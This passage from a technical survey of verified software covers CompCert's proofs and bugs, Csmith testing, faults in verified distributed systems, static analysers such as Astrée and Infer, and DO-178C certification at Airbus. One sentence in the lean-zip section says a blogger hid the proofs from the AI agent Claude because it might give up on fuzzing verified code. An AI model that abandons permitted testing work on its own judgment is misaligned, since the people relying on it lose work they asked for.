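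The compiler may also stop with an error. As Leroy points out, a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so ordinary tests still have to show that CompCert is useful.

The theorem does not cover programs that do something the C standard leaves undefined. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018), in *CompCert*, give the example of a program that writes to the third element of a two-element array. The write may land in unused space. It may overwrite the function's return address, after which anything can happen. Or the compiler may remove the write because nothing reads the array. All three outcomes are consistent with the theorem, so someone must first show that the source program has no undefined behaviour.

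If engineers have shown that, and have also proved that every behaviour of S meets a specification, the theorem implies that every behaviour of C meets it too, so they don't need a second proof about the machine code.

### One proof for each pass

CompCert translates a program in small passes. In 2018 it had 20, with 11 intermediate languages between C and the final code. One pass might only simplify loops, and another might only replace calculations with results computed during compilation. Refinements chain together, so the developers can prove each pass correct separately, but they need a formal definition of every language involved.

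The proof for a pass relates the states of the original and translated programs, much as seL4's refinement proof relates two descriptions of the kernel. But CompCert's developers work in the opposite direction, showing that the translated program can match every step of the original with the same inputs and outputs. This is usually easier, and it is enough if the translated program has only one possible behaviour for given inputs, because that behaviour must then be one the original allows.

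Some passes rely on algorithms that are hard to prove correct. One is register allocation, which decides where the processor will keep each variable. Take this small program:

```
a = read();
b = read();
c = a + b;
print(c);
```

The variables a and b need different registers, because the value of a is still in use when the program reads b. But c can reuse a's register, since nothing uses a after the addition. A real function may have hundreds of variables that must share a few registers. Finding a good assignment is like colouring a map with few colours so that neighbouring countries differ.

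CompCert's developers left the colouring algorithm unproved. They wrote a much simpler checker, proved that correct, and had it inspect the algorithm's output each time the compiler runs. It confirms that:

1. no two variables whose values the program still needs share a register;
2. no variable sits in a register that other code will overwrite while the program still needs its value;
3. whole numbers and floating-point numbers go into registers of the right kind.

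If a check fails, compilation stops, so a bug in the colouring algorithm can prevent CompCert from compiling a program but cannot make it produce wrong code.

The proof of the pass then depends only on these conditions. The proof's invariant is that, for every variable the program still needs, the assigned register contains the variable's value. The invariant can't cover all variables, because once c has taken over a's register, that register no longer contains a's value.

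In 2009 the whole development was 42,000 lines of Rocq, 76% of them proof, and had taken about three person-years. By 2018 it had grown to 100,000 lines and six person-years.

### What Csmith found

Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah spent three years testing C compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. Each test had three steps:

1. Csmith generated a program that ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its global variables.
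2. Several compilers translated the program, and the researchers ran each result.
3. If the checksums differed, at least one compiler was wrong. The majority usually showed which.

This works only if every generated program has a single correct result. The C standard of 1999 lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of choice that it leaves to the compiler, and Csmith's programs must not depend on any of them. Csmith analyses each program while generating it and discards unsafe fragments. For example, it does not generate p + func() if func might change p, because the result would depend on which side the program evaluates first. It also puts checks around arithmetic that might overflow. About 10% of the programs apparently never finished, so the researchers set a time limit.

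The team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the other main open-source compiler. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Four of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared even with optimisation switched off.

People often say that Csmith found no bugs in CompCert. In fact, it found six that silently produced wrong code. One affected this expression:

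```
-1 <= (1 && x)
```

The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and the result should be 1. CompCert 1.6 produced 0 because it used an unsigned comparison instead of a signed one, which turned −1 into the largest possible value. All six bugs were in the front end, which prepares the C source code for the later passes and had no proof at the time.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. A function that needed 44,432 bytes of stack memory led to an instruction containing that number, but the real instruction has only a signed 16-bit field for it, which is too small. The model omitted this limit, so the proof was valid for the model but not for the real processor. The assembler, which turns instructions into binary code, rejected the result, so no wrong program came out. Csmith also made CompCert crash in a handful of cases.

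Partly because of these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to the number conversions that had gone wrong. Yang and colleagues then tested CompCert for about six CPU-years, and in early 2011 its development version was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong-code errors. The mistaken retelling probably goes back to this result, which CompCert's website quotes without mentioning the six earlier errors.

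The result is still impressive. Yang and colleagues had tuned Csmith to stress the middle part of a compiler, where most optimisation happens, and found errors there in every other compiler they tested. They found none in the middle part of CompCert, which is exactly the part the proof covers. But Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, so the six CPU-years of testing are not evidence about those features.

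### Bugs in CompCert since 2011

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviews the bugs found in CompCert and two variants. None was in the verified parts. Two were in the front end, and most were in the final stages, where unverified code expands complicated operations and prints the instructions as text.

| Unproved part | Fault | Consequence |
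|---|---|---|
| Front end | Confused two variables with the same name when calculating a size | An array of 3 bytes where the standard requires 4 |
| Printing | Put the operands of some multiply-and-add instructions in the wrong order | Wrong results, but only if the programmer had asked for that instruction |
| Printing, in the variant CompCert-KVX | Printed "and" instead of "nand" | Wrong results for a rare expression |
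| Memory copying | Tested wrongly whether two registers were the same | Silently wrong code on four processor families |
| Processor model | Omitted some registers that certain operations overwrite | Apparently none so far |

The last fault did no harm because CompCert never kept lasting data in the omitted registers. But some compilers save time by not storing a function's return address when the function calls no others. If a developer had added this standard optimisation for two of the processor families, CompCert would have produced functions that return to the wrong place, and every proof would still have succeeded.

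Monniaux and Boulmé also found that CompCert assumes a request for memory always succeeds. In theory, a proved optimisation could therefore remove a programmer's check for running out of memory. They know of no optimisation in CompCert that does so.

They report that the proof assistant, Rocq, has had about one critical bug a year, but they know of none that let a false proof into CompCert. They also found no faults caused by translating the Rocq text into a program. They remark that academics pay a lot of attention to these risks, while systematically testing every printed instruction would catch the kind of bug that actually occurs.

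The claim that CompCert has far fewer bugs than ordinary compilers still rests largely on the older studies. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) cites the 2011 experiment for it. The developers of CompCert-KVX regularly run Csmith and a newer generator, YARPGen, and compare the results with GCC's on a simulated processor. This testing exposes individual bugs, like the misprinted "nand", but does not compare many compilers as the 2011 experiment did.

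CompCert's theorem also has to be compatible with the proof about the source code. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser of the seL4 project, who prefers to compile with GCC and check the output afterwards, because CompCert's proof is in a different logic from seL4's and he cannot be certain that both make the same assumptions about what C programs mean. Even a small difference could mean that the two proofs, though each valid, don't together show that the compiled code is correct.

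### Speed and industrial use

In Leroy's tests on a PowerPC computer, programs compiled with CompCert ran more than twice as fast as those compiled with GCC without optimisation. They were 7% slower than with GCC's first optimisation level and 12% slower than with its second. Leroy used GCC 4.0.1, which is now very old, and a small set of test programs that he had to assemble because the standard ones used features CompCert did not yet support.

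For safety-critical software, CompCert's output should often be compared with unoptimised code, since a trusted compiler lets engineers switch optimisation back on. MTU Friedrichshafen, which builds diesel engines for the emergency generators of nuclear power plants, moved its engine controller to CompCert. *Formally verified compilation*, from AbsInt, which sells CompCert, quotes MTU as saying that the total processor load was about 28% smaller than with its conventional compiler. The figure comes from calculated upper limits on running time, the relevant measure for a controller that must meet deadlines.

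Kästner and colleagues, some of whom work at MTU, explain why the company wanted to replace its old compiler. New bugs kept turning up, and for each one engineers had to find out whether it affected the controller and sometimes change correct code to avoid it. Once the supplier stopped supporting that version, MTU could either pay for checks on whether later bugs affected it or bear the expense of approving a new version.

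CompCert's proof stops at assembly code, so MTU still needs an ordinary assembler and linker to produce the finished program. A tool called Valex compares that program with CompCert's output after every build. The engineers also had to justify the compiler to nuclear regulators. Aviation also requires this process, called tool qualification. Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues evaluated CompCert at Airbus for flight-control programs at the most critical level in *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*.

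Berard and Kreckel describe CompCert's use at Framatome, whose TELEPERM XS platform can shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Engineers draw a diagram of connected blocks, each performing a standard function, and a generator turns the diagram into C. A second program, which shares no code with the generator, checks that the C contains the same blocks and connections as the diagram and runs each block before any block that uses its output. CompCert compiles the C only after this check. Framatome does not use any of CompCert's unproved extensions.

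The generated programs spend a lot of time copying signals within memory, and the code CompCert produced for this was slow. CompCert expanded each copy separately, in the same unproved part of the compiler where the register error in the table had occurred. Berard and colleagues modified a variant of CompCert to merge neighbouring copies and move more bytes at a time. They proved the expansion correct, leaving only a simple translation of single copy instructions unproved. In 2022, Monniaux and Boulmé had recommended moving such decisions into proved code.

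On 82 processors from a real safety system's design, the functions that route input signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average. Reordering the variables in the generated C raised this to 1.90. Framatome has not yet put the change into its product.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

CompCert is a single program, and compilers interact with the outside world in an unusually simple way, by reading and writing files. Distributed systems, in which several machines keep copies of the same data, depend much more on networks and disks. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three such systems with machine-checked proofs (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar). They found 16 bugs by reading the code, disrupting the network and the file system, and checking whether bugs in one system also occurred in the others.

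| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface between proved and unproved code | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved data before safely storing the new data, so a crash in between lost both |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out a repeated request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

Most of the interface bugs came from wrong assumptions about the network or the operating system. Verdi's programmers expected one read from the network to always deliver a whole request, and the server crashed when only part of a request arrived. Verdi also used line breaks to separate commands without checking whether a client's data contained any, so a client could hide extra commands inside one request. Chapar accepted duplicate messages, and a late duplicate could replace new data with old. Nine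 of the 11 interface bugs could make a server crash or hang.

One of them arose in code that Rocq had generated from a proved function. The function builds a list by calling itself once for every entry. When one server was more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of stack memory while building the list and crashed. The proof covered the function's result but not its memory use.

Fonseca and colleagues confirmed the fault in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the program so that it no longer recognised repeated requests. The proof still passed. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not regard it as a bug, because their definition of correctness did not require the program to recognise repeated requests. Someone building a payment service on IronFleet might have expected the proof to cover this.

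IronFleet came with incompatible library files that made the prover crash, and the build tool had a bug that kept it from detecting the crash. Together, these bugs could make any program pass verification, including one that asserted something false. The bugs were not in the parts of the tools that do the reasoning.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the machines agree on their data, but found none. They found 12 protocol errors in a year of bug reports for four unverified systems. They warn against comparing the totals, because the verified systems were research prototypes that did far less and had far fewer users. But protocols are hard to get right, and such a long, targeted search would probably have exposed some errors in unproved prototypes.

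### Fuzzing lean-zip

The 2026 fuzzing of lean-zip, a compression library proved correct in Lean, had a similar outcome. The blogger at kirancodes.me removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to an AI agent, Claude, which might give up if it learned that the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and hand-wrote 48 files that imitated known attacks on similar software.

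Four inputs caused crashes. The unproved archive reader took the size of a compressed file from the archive's header and requested that much memory, so a tiny file with a listed size of several exabytes could crash the program. The standard unzip program avoids this by comparing the listed size with the size of the archive. The memory error in Lean's runtime was more serious, because it was in the function that reserves space for arrays of bytes and numbers. It affected every version of Lean until then, so other verified programs that let an attacker choose the size of a read could have the same weakness.

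The absence of memory errors in the verified code is fairly weak evidence for the value of its proofs, because Lean's type system already prevents most such errors, even in programs with no proofs. The best-known theorem about lean-zip is instead that decompressing compressed data returns the original. This would also be true of a library that left all data unchanged, so a user needs further theorems or tests to know that lean-zip compresses anything or can exchange files with other programs.

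### How to audit verified software

All these bugs were in the trusted computing base, so an auditor with limited time should start there:

1. Check that the verification tools can report failure. Add a false statement to the program, stop the prover halfway through, and run it with too little memory. The build should fail each time. Do this on the machine that builds the released version, because faulty libraries or settings may exist only there.
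2. Test the specification by breaking the program on purpose. Delete a check or an update and run the proof again. If it still passes, nobody has specified what the deleted line was for. Fonseca and colleagues automated this with random changes, and their tool needed between 18 and about 8,000 attempts on average, depending on the function, to find changes that disabled IronFleet's detection of repeated requests.
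3. Derive consequences from the specification, preferably with someone who did not write it. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single request could take the counter to any value.
4. List what the proved code assumes about the code around it, and test each assumption separately. Drop, repeat and reorder messages, interrupt writes to disk, and make calls to the operating system fail.
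5. Try extreme sizes. The oversized stack frame in CompCert, Verdi's long list and the memory error in Lean's runtime all came from a quantity larger than someone had expected.
6. Compare the finished program with an independent one on the same inputs, as Csmith does. This can reveal a wrong specification or hardware model, which no amount of rechecking the proof will do.

Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tools for several of these steps, and it detects 13 of their 16 bugs. They designed it after finding the bugs, so it would probably do less well on a new system. It misses the stack overflow in Verdi because that bug depends on how much memory the proved code uses. So the proved code still needs some tests under realistic loads, but an auditor can spend much less time searching it for logic errors.

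## Ruling out run-time errors in large programs with static analysis

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight because of one unprotected number conversion. The line of code, which Miné (2012) reproduces in the lecture slides *Introduction*, converts a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, whose largest value is 32,767. The number depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity and exceeded that limit. According to the Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the backup guidance unit shut down, and the active unit, which ran the same program, shut down 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then interpreted the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. Miné's 2014 slides put the cost at more than $370 million.

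Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could overflow in a conversion, but they protected only four, to keep the processor's load below 80%. They believed that the other three were physically limited or had a wide safety margin. One of these was the horizontal velocity. The belief was true of it on Ariane 4, which used almost the same program, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

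An overflow like this is a run-time error, as are division by zero and access outside an array. Sound static analysis can prove that a program has no such errors, and nobody has to write a specification first, because the rules of the programming language already exclude them. A sound analyser would have flagged the Ariane conversion unless it could prove the conversion safe. But it relies on engineers to supply the ranges of the program's inputs, and if they had based those ranges on Ariane 4's trajectory, it might have passed the conversion too.

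Around 1993, the French institute INRIA developed a research tool for detecting run-time errors. Engineers later scaled it up for Ariane 5's software, and Polyspace Technologies, now part of MathWorks, turned it into a product.

### Following every possible value at once

No tool can decide for every program whether it may have a run-time error, as work by Church, Gödel and Turing in the 1930s implies. Abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s, gets around this by approximating. The analyser does not follow each value a variable can take. It calculates a description that covers all of them, such as an interval. Take a loop that fills an array a with positions 0 to 9:

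```
i := 0
while i < 10 do
    a[i] := 0
    i := i + 1
```

1. When the program first reaches the loop test, i is 0, so its interval is [0, 0].
2. One pass through the loop raises i to 1. At the test i can now be 0 or 1, so the interval becomes [0, 1].
3. Another pass would give [0, 2], and so on. Some loops would need millions of rounds, and others would never settle. Since the upper end keeps growing, the analyser replaces it with infinity. This jump is called widening.
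4. The analyser checks whether "i is at least 0" is an invariant. The program enters the loop only if i is below 10, so i lies in [0, 9] there and in [1, 10] after the addition. Together with the starting value this gives [0, 10], which contains nothing below 0, so the invariant holds.
5. The same calculation shows that i never exceeds 10 at the test, so the analyser narrows the interval to [0, 10].

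Inside the loop, i lies in [0, 9], which matches the array's valid indices, so every access is within bounds. The proof would take no longer for an array of a million elements.

Now suppose the loop also copies i into a variable j and then writes to a[i − j]. Since i and j are equal, the program always writes to position 0. But the analyser records only that each variable lies in [0, 9], so it computes that i − j could be as low as −9 and raises a false alarm about a possible access before the start of the array.

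A richer abstract domain, or kind of description, can remove it. The octagon domain records limits on the sums and differences of pairs of variables, such as i − j ≤ 0. The extra precision slows the analysis, because the running time grows with the cube of the number of variables.

### From 1,200 alarms to none at Airbus

Airbus wanted an analyser for flight-control software, which has very few bugs because its programmers work under strict rules. Mauborgne writes in *ASTRÉE* that a tool that finds only some bugs would have been useless there. Airbus needed proof that no bugs were left, with few false alarms to investigate. A group at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began writing such a tool, Astrée, in November 2001.

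*A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, by Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003), reports on the analysis of a control program with 132,000 lines of C and about 10,000 global variables. Their earlier, more general analyser raised 1,200 false alarms on it. Their new analyser, Astrée, raised 11, and only 3 on some versions of the program. A run took 1 hour 40 minutes, or 40 minutes when it reused only the octagons that had been useful in earlier runs. According to the École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, in November 2003 Astrée proved the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, also 132,000 lines, free of run-time errors in 80 minutes with no false alarms.

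The developers could do this because they specialised the tool for one family of programs. A generator writes most of the code from engineers' diagrams, so the same patterns recur, and removing one cause of imprecision often eliminated dozens or hundreds of false alarms. The programs use no recursion, request no memory while running, and repeat a single loop once per clock tick. Blanchet and colleagues started from a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could treat every alarm as false and refine the analyser until the alarm disappeared.

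Some refinements use facts about flight control. Widening makes it appear that a counter of external events could overflow. But the counter rises at most once per tick, so Astrée bounds it by the number of ticks in the longest possible flight.

Digital filters, which smooth signals, needed new mathematics. A typical filter calculates each output from the last output x, the one before it, y, and a term t for the new input:

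new x = a × x − b × y + t

Take a = 1.5, b = 0.7 and t between −1 and 1. If x and y lie between −M and M, intervals show only that the new x lies between −(2.2M + 1) and 2.2M + 1. The range more than doubles at each step, and the analyser soon reports an overflow. In reality the outputs stay small. Blanchet and colleagues proved that, for suitable a and b, each step preserves the condition

x² − a × x × y + b × y² ≤ k

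if k is large enough. This keeps the pair (x, y) inside an ellipse. For the filter above, k = 37.5 is enough, and if the outputs start at 0, x always stays between −14 and 14. Astrée finds such filters in the code and adds an allowance for rounding errors.

Airbus engineers then had to tune the tool for each program. In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris describe tuning it for about 200,000 lines of control code, which took six hours to analyse on each run.

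| Stage | Alarms |
|---|---|
| First run | 467 |
| After Astrée's developers added an option to widen less often | 327 |
| After engineers had Astrée analyse each position in an interpolation table separately | 11 |
| End of the work | 0 |

At least one of the last 11 was real. The program checked that two hardware inputs were both at least 25, then divided by their sum. But it read the inputs again for the division, and they might have dropped to zero in between. The Remote Agent and Amazon's DNS software had failed in the same way.

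Engineers have to clear every alarm to obtain the proof. After reporting that a division by x might fail, Astrée analyses the following lines as if x were not zero, so a real error can hide others. Even with no alarms left, the proof covers only run-time errors. Souyris and Delmas stress in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that the proof does not show the program to be safe.

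Astrée is less precise outside the family of programs it was designed for. Another Airbus program keeps 52 lists of message conversions in one table. Astrée combined the latest starting position, 1,117, with the longest list, 342 entries, and calculated that the program might read as far as position 1,458, well past the end of the real data. No list extends that far. The engineers could not remove this false alarm by tuning alone, so Astrée's developers had to change the tool. Delmas and Souyris conclude that a supplier of such a tool must be ready to adapt it whenever a customer's code changes.

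The method has continued to work on larger programs. Cousot (2007) puts the A380's flight-control software at a million lines, and *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) reports that the developers could remove all false alarms on Airbus control software of up to that size. AbsInt, which has sold Astrée since 2009, also lists its use on the docking software of a European cargo spacecraft and in work for the car supplier Helbako. The original Astrée could not analyse programs with several threads. *INS*, from the French research funding agency ANR, describes AstréeA, an extension for such programs, and says that Airbus gave its developers a 1.6-million-line example.

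### Tools that accept missed errors

Most companies' code is much less uniform. According to the École Normale Supérieure, general-purpose analysers raise false alarms on 10 to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even a rate of 1% would mean 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations.

Coverity, which began selling a bug-finding tool in 2002, gave up soundness to limit false alarms. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey and colleagues (2010) explain that the tool skips code that would cause too many false alarms, sometimes entire files. In their experience, users start to ignore a tool when more than 30% of its warnings are false, so they aimed for less than 20%. By December 2009, about 700 customers had licensed the tool.

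Users also dismissed true warnings that they did not understand. One programmer insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one position past the end of an array. Coverity dropped some checks because their warnings were too hard to explain, and for many years it did not report concurrency errors. Customers with more than about 1,000 warnings often recorded the existing ones and fixed only new ones. Bessey and colleagues think this is fairly sensible, because changing code that has worked for years can break it.

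Facebook's analyser Infer grew out of research on program proofs. Fisher and colleagues class it as sound, but its developers do not promise that it finds every error. In *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, Distefano and colleagues (2019) write that they balance missed bugs against warnings that nobody acts on. To handle tens of millions of lines of code, Infer summarises what each procedure can do and uses the summary wherever the program calls that procedure, so when a programmer changes one procedure, Infer does not have to reanalyse all the others.

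At first Infer analysed the whole Android codebase every night. Its developers assigned 20 to 30 of the warnings to the programmers they thought best able to fix them, but almost none of those programmers did. The developers then had Infer comment on each change during code review, usually within about 15 minutes.

| When programmers saw the warnings | Share they fixed |
|---|---|
| In a list after the nightly run | Near 0% |
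| During code review | Over 70% |

The analysis was the same in both cases, as was its rate of false alarms, which its developers believed to be under 20%. Programmers told the developers that a warning from the nightly list interrupted other work and often concerned code they had not written. During review, programmers were already thinking about the code. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) describes a similar problem with other tools. Warnings that arrived after a change had been merged became tasks, and an engineer could easily have hundreds waiting.

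The comparison was uncontrolled. The nightly list contained faults in existing code, some of which may have been harmless for years, while the review comments concerned faults programmers had just introduced. The first figure also rests on only a few dozen warnings. The difference therefore probably reflects the choice of warnings as well as their timing, but the quality of the analysis cannot explain a difference this large. A high fix rate also does not prove that the warnings were true, since programmers may change correct code to make a comment go away.

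### Choosing between a guarantee and a usable tool

Peter O'Hearn, who worked on Infer, argued in a talk (O'Hearn 2016) that analysers should be judged by their fix rate, not their false-alarm rate. Infer has done very well by that standard. Facebook's programmers fixed more than 100,000 of its warnings between 2014 and 2019. If a sound analyser raises thousands of alarms that nobody examines, it produces neither fixes nor a proof that the program is free of run-time errors.

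But fix rates don't measure the errors a tool misses, and those can go unnoticed for a long time. A fault in Coverity's early research tool made it ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months. Bessey and colleagues admit that customers rarely notice missed errors unless they plant a bug as a test or have just suffered from one.

A guarantee is worth pursuing when a single failure could destroy an aircraft or a rocket, the code follows strict rules, and the company has the resources to examine every alarm. Facebook had thousands of code changes a day and could repair its website within hours, so it gained more from quick warnings that programmers would act on than from a guarantee. New projects can also avoid some of these errors by using a memory-safe language.

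Security falls between the two, because attackers search for whatever the tool has missed. Facebook's security analyser, Zoncolan, follows data from untrusted users to sensitive parts of the code, and it considers every procedure that an ambiguous call might reach. It can analyse 100 million lines in under 30 minutes. Security engineers, who can tolerate more false alarms, see every alarm, while programmers get automatic comments only for the most reliable kinds. In one six-month period before the 2019 article, Zoncolan stopped 211 severe problems during code review and found another 122 in existing code.

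Distefano and colleagues knew of only about 11 vulnerabilities that Zoncolan had missed, but they counted a vulnerability as missed only if it was in a category the tool was supposed to detect and someone had found it by other means. They report that Zoncolan detected 43.3% of Facebook's severe security bugs, so more than half were found in other ways.

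## Getting proofs accepted in avionics certification

A proof saves an aircraft maker money only if the aviation authorities accept it in place of tests. For commercial aircraft, the relevant standard is DO-178C, which the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE issued in late 2011. Under its predecessor, DO-178B of 1992, a company could add proofs to its tests but had to negotiate with the authorities to drop any tests. DO-178C has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, that explains when a proof can replace a test.

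### What DO-178C requires

Authorities approve an aircraft as a whole. A safety assessment considers what could happen if each function failed, and the worst outcome determines the level assigned to the software involved. That level sets how many objectives developers must meet and how thoroughly their tests must exercise the code.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
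|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition within every decision (MC/DC) |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No minimum |
| E | None | 0 | No minimum |

Many objectives concern the path from requirements to code. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* explains that high-level requirements define the behaviour of the complete software, and that engineers refine them into low-level requirements for its parts. A high-level requirement might be that the program never enters a certain error state, and a low-level one might be that a function computes certain outputs from certain inputs. Engineers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement.

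Developers derive tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code the tests exercise, known as structural coverage. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may do something no requirement calls for.

Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. In its strictest form, every condition in a decision needs a pair of tests in which only that condition changes and the outcome changes with it. Suppose the panels that destroy a wing's lift after landing should extend when this is true:

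armed and (wheels spinning or landing gear compressed)

Four tests are enough:

| Test | Armed | Spinning | Compressed | Panels extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 isolate the effect of arming, tests 1 and 3 the effect of the wheels, and tests 3 and 4 the effect of the landing gear. A decision with n conditions may need only n + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2^n.

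Tests that achieve full MC/DC can still miss errors. If a programmer had written "spinning or compressed, but not both", all four tests would pass, but the panels would stay shut in an ordinary landing, when the wheels are spinning and the gear is compressed. Someone deriving tests from the requirements would probably think to test an ordinary landing, but MC/DC does not require it.

Testing on this scale is expensive. In *Testing or Formal Verification*, Moy and Ledinot (2013) cite projects that spent up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development. In *Formalise to automate*, Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues (2018) report that verification accounted for about 70% of development costs at Airbus.

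### What a proof can replace under DO-333

Developers can use proofs instead of tests to show that the software meets its high-level and low-level requirements and copes with abnormal inputs. They still have to run the program on the real computer, and in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, Souyris, Wiels and colleagues expect this will always be necessary. They also warn against cutting tests too far, because a new aircraft often has new flight-control hardware as well as new software, and the software tests help expose hardware defects.

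A company that wants credit for a proof must meet three requirements. The method must be sound, which rules out bug-finding tools like Coverity's. Engineers must know and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can deliver. And since most proofs are about source code, the company must show that the result also holds for the compiled program. It can analyse the compiler's output or use a verified compiler such as CompCert. Military Embedded Systems describes another check for SPARK, a form of Ada in which contracts (the conditions a function must satisfy) can run as part of the program. Engineers run the integration tests with the contracts switched on, because a compiler error would very probably make a contract fail. They then run the tests again with the contracts off to confirm that the outputs are the same.

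Structural coverage makes no sense for a proof, because a proof does not run the code. DO-333 replaces it with four activities. An example from Brahmi and colleagues' work at Airbus shows what they involve. A function reports whether a data transfer has finished, and its contract has four clauses:

- The function reads the hardware's status register exactly once.
- If the "busy" bit is set, it returns BUSY.
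- If "busy" is clear and the "error" bit is set, it returns ERROR.
- If both bits are clear, it returns OK.

The first clause prevents the function from reading two different values if the hardware changes in between, a fault that Astrée exposed in another Airbus program. For this function, the four activities would be:

1. **Check that the evidence covers every requirement.** Engineers prove all four clauses and justify the assumptions behind the proofs.
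2. **Check that the requirements are complete.** The three cases do not overlap, and together they cover every combination of the two bits. A tool can confirm this. It cannot discover that the hardware has a third important bit that nobody mentioned.
3. **Check the flow of data.** The result must depend on the status register and on nothing else.
4. **Look for code that no requirement explains.** The proofs already limit what any reachable code can do, so what remains is mainly code that can never run. People have to look for it by reading, because no practical tool can find all such code without a flood of false alarms.

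### Qualifying the tools

If a tool replaces work that the standard requires, its user has to show that it is dependable, as set out in a companion document, DO-330. Its requirements are stricter for tools that produce flight code, such as code generators, because they can insert an error, while a verification tool can only fail to detect one.

Under the older rules, qualifying Caveat, the first proof tool Airbus adopted, meant running it on representative cases and checking that it gave the expected answers. This is much weaker evidence than the proofs Airbus wanted from Caveat. Wagner's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes a study for NASA of a stronger approach. A model checker writes out a proof of its conclusion, called a certificate, which a separate program checks. The company can then qualify the checking program instead of the model checker, much as users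 of Isabelle rely on its small kernel. The study simulated the qualification of the model checker Kind 2.

Keeping a tool qualified also costs money. Airbus had to qualify each tool for particular combinations of options, processors, operating systems and libraries, and the number of combinations grew quickly. For older aircraft, it had to preserve or emulate obsolete computers to run the approved tools. Its newer build system detects when a tool is about to run in an unqualified setting and automatically reruns the qualification tests. Training is another obstacle. According to a seminar description from Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, most practising engineers do not understand soundness well, even though they must provide evidence of it.

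### Unit proofs at Airbus

Airbus began using Caveat in 2002, nine years before DO-333. It applied the tool to a critical program for the A380 and later to parts of the software for the A400M and A350. Airbus called the method unit proof, after the unit tests it replaced, and the authorities agreed to it as an alternative to DO-178B's requirements. Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris (2006), in *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software*, write that unit proof changed only the design phase and unit verification in the development process.

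At Airbus, an engineer writes a contract for each C function during design, a programmer writes the function, and Caveat tries to prove that the function satisfies the contract. Caveat examines each function separately, with stand-ins for the functions it calls, so Airbus needs integration tests to catch cases where one programmer misunderstood what another's function does. Caveat also assumes that the code has no run-time errors, so Airbus needs separate analyses to check for them.

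By 2010 Caveat was becoming obsolete, although it completed 96% of its proofs automatically. CEA, the French research centre that had developed it, offered a newer tool, Frama-C/WP, as a replacement. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson and Souyris, 2017) reports that the new tool completed less than 50% of proofs automatically on trial modules in 2011, and that CEA took until 2014 to match Caveat. An aircraft may stay in service for decades, so a company that relies on proofs needs someone who can maintain the prover for that long.

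Airbus then rebuilt its whole process around formal contracts. From one contract, its tools can generate either the proof obligations or most of a unit test, so a team can fall back on testing without rewriting the design. *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2019) reports results after two years. About 60 developers, each with 12 days of training, had worked on three new products with 3,315 C functions. They proved 98.5% of the functions and tested the others. Only 10% needed a person to write loop invariants, and 2.3% needed help to complete a proof. If the 230 assembly routines, which the tool cannot handle, are included, the proved share was about 92%. Airbus made the process mandatory for all new avionics software it develops itself.

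The savings are less certain. Moy and Ledinot say unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, mostly because engineers can rerun the proofs after a change, but they give no figure for Airbus. The new process was supposed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. In 2018 Brahmi and colleagues had not reached that target. They expected to save 50% but had no firm measurements. According to the 2019 results, projects kept to their schedules, but the results don't include costs.

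They also admit that some developers wrote the contract after the code. That defeats much of the purpose, because a contract copied from the code will contain the code's mistakes, and the proof will succeed anyway.

### Dassault and the NASA case studies

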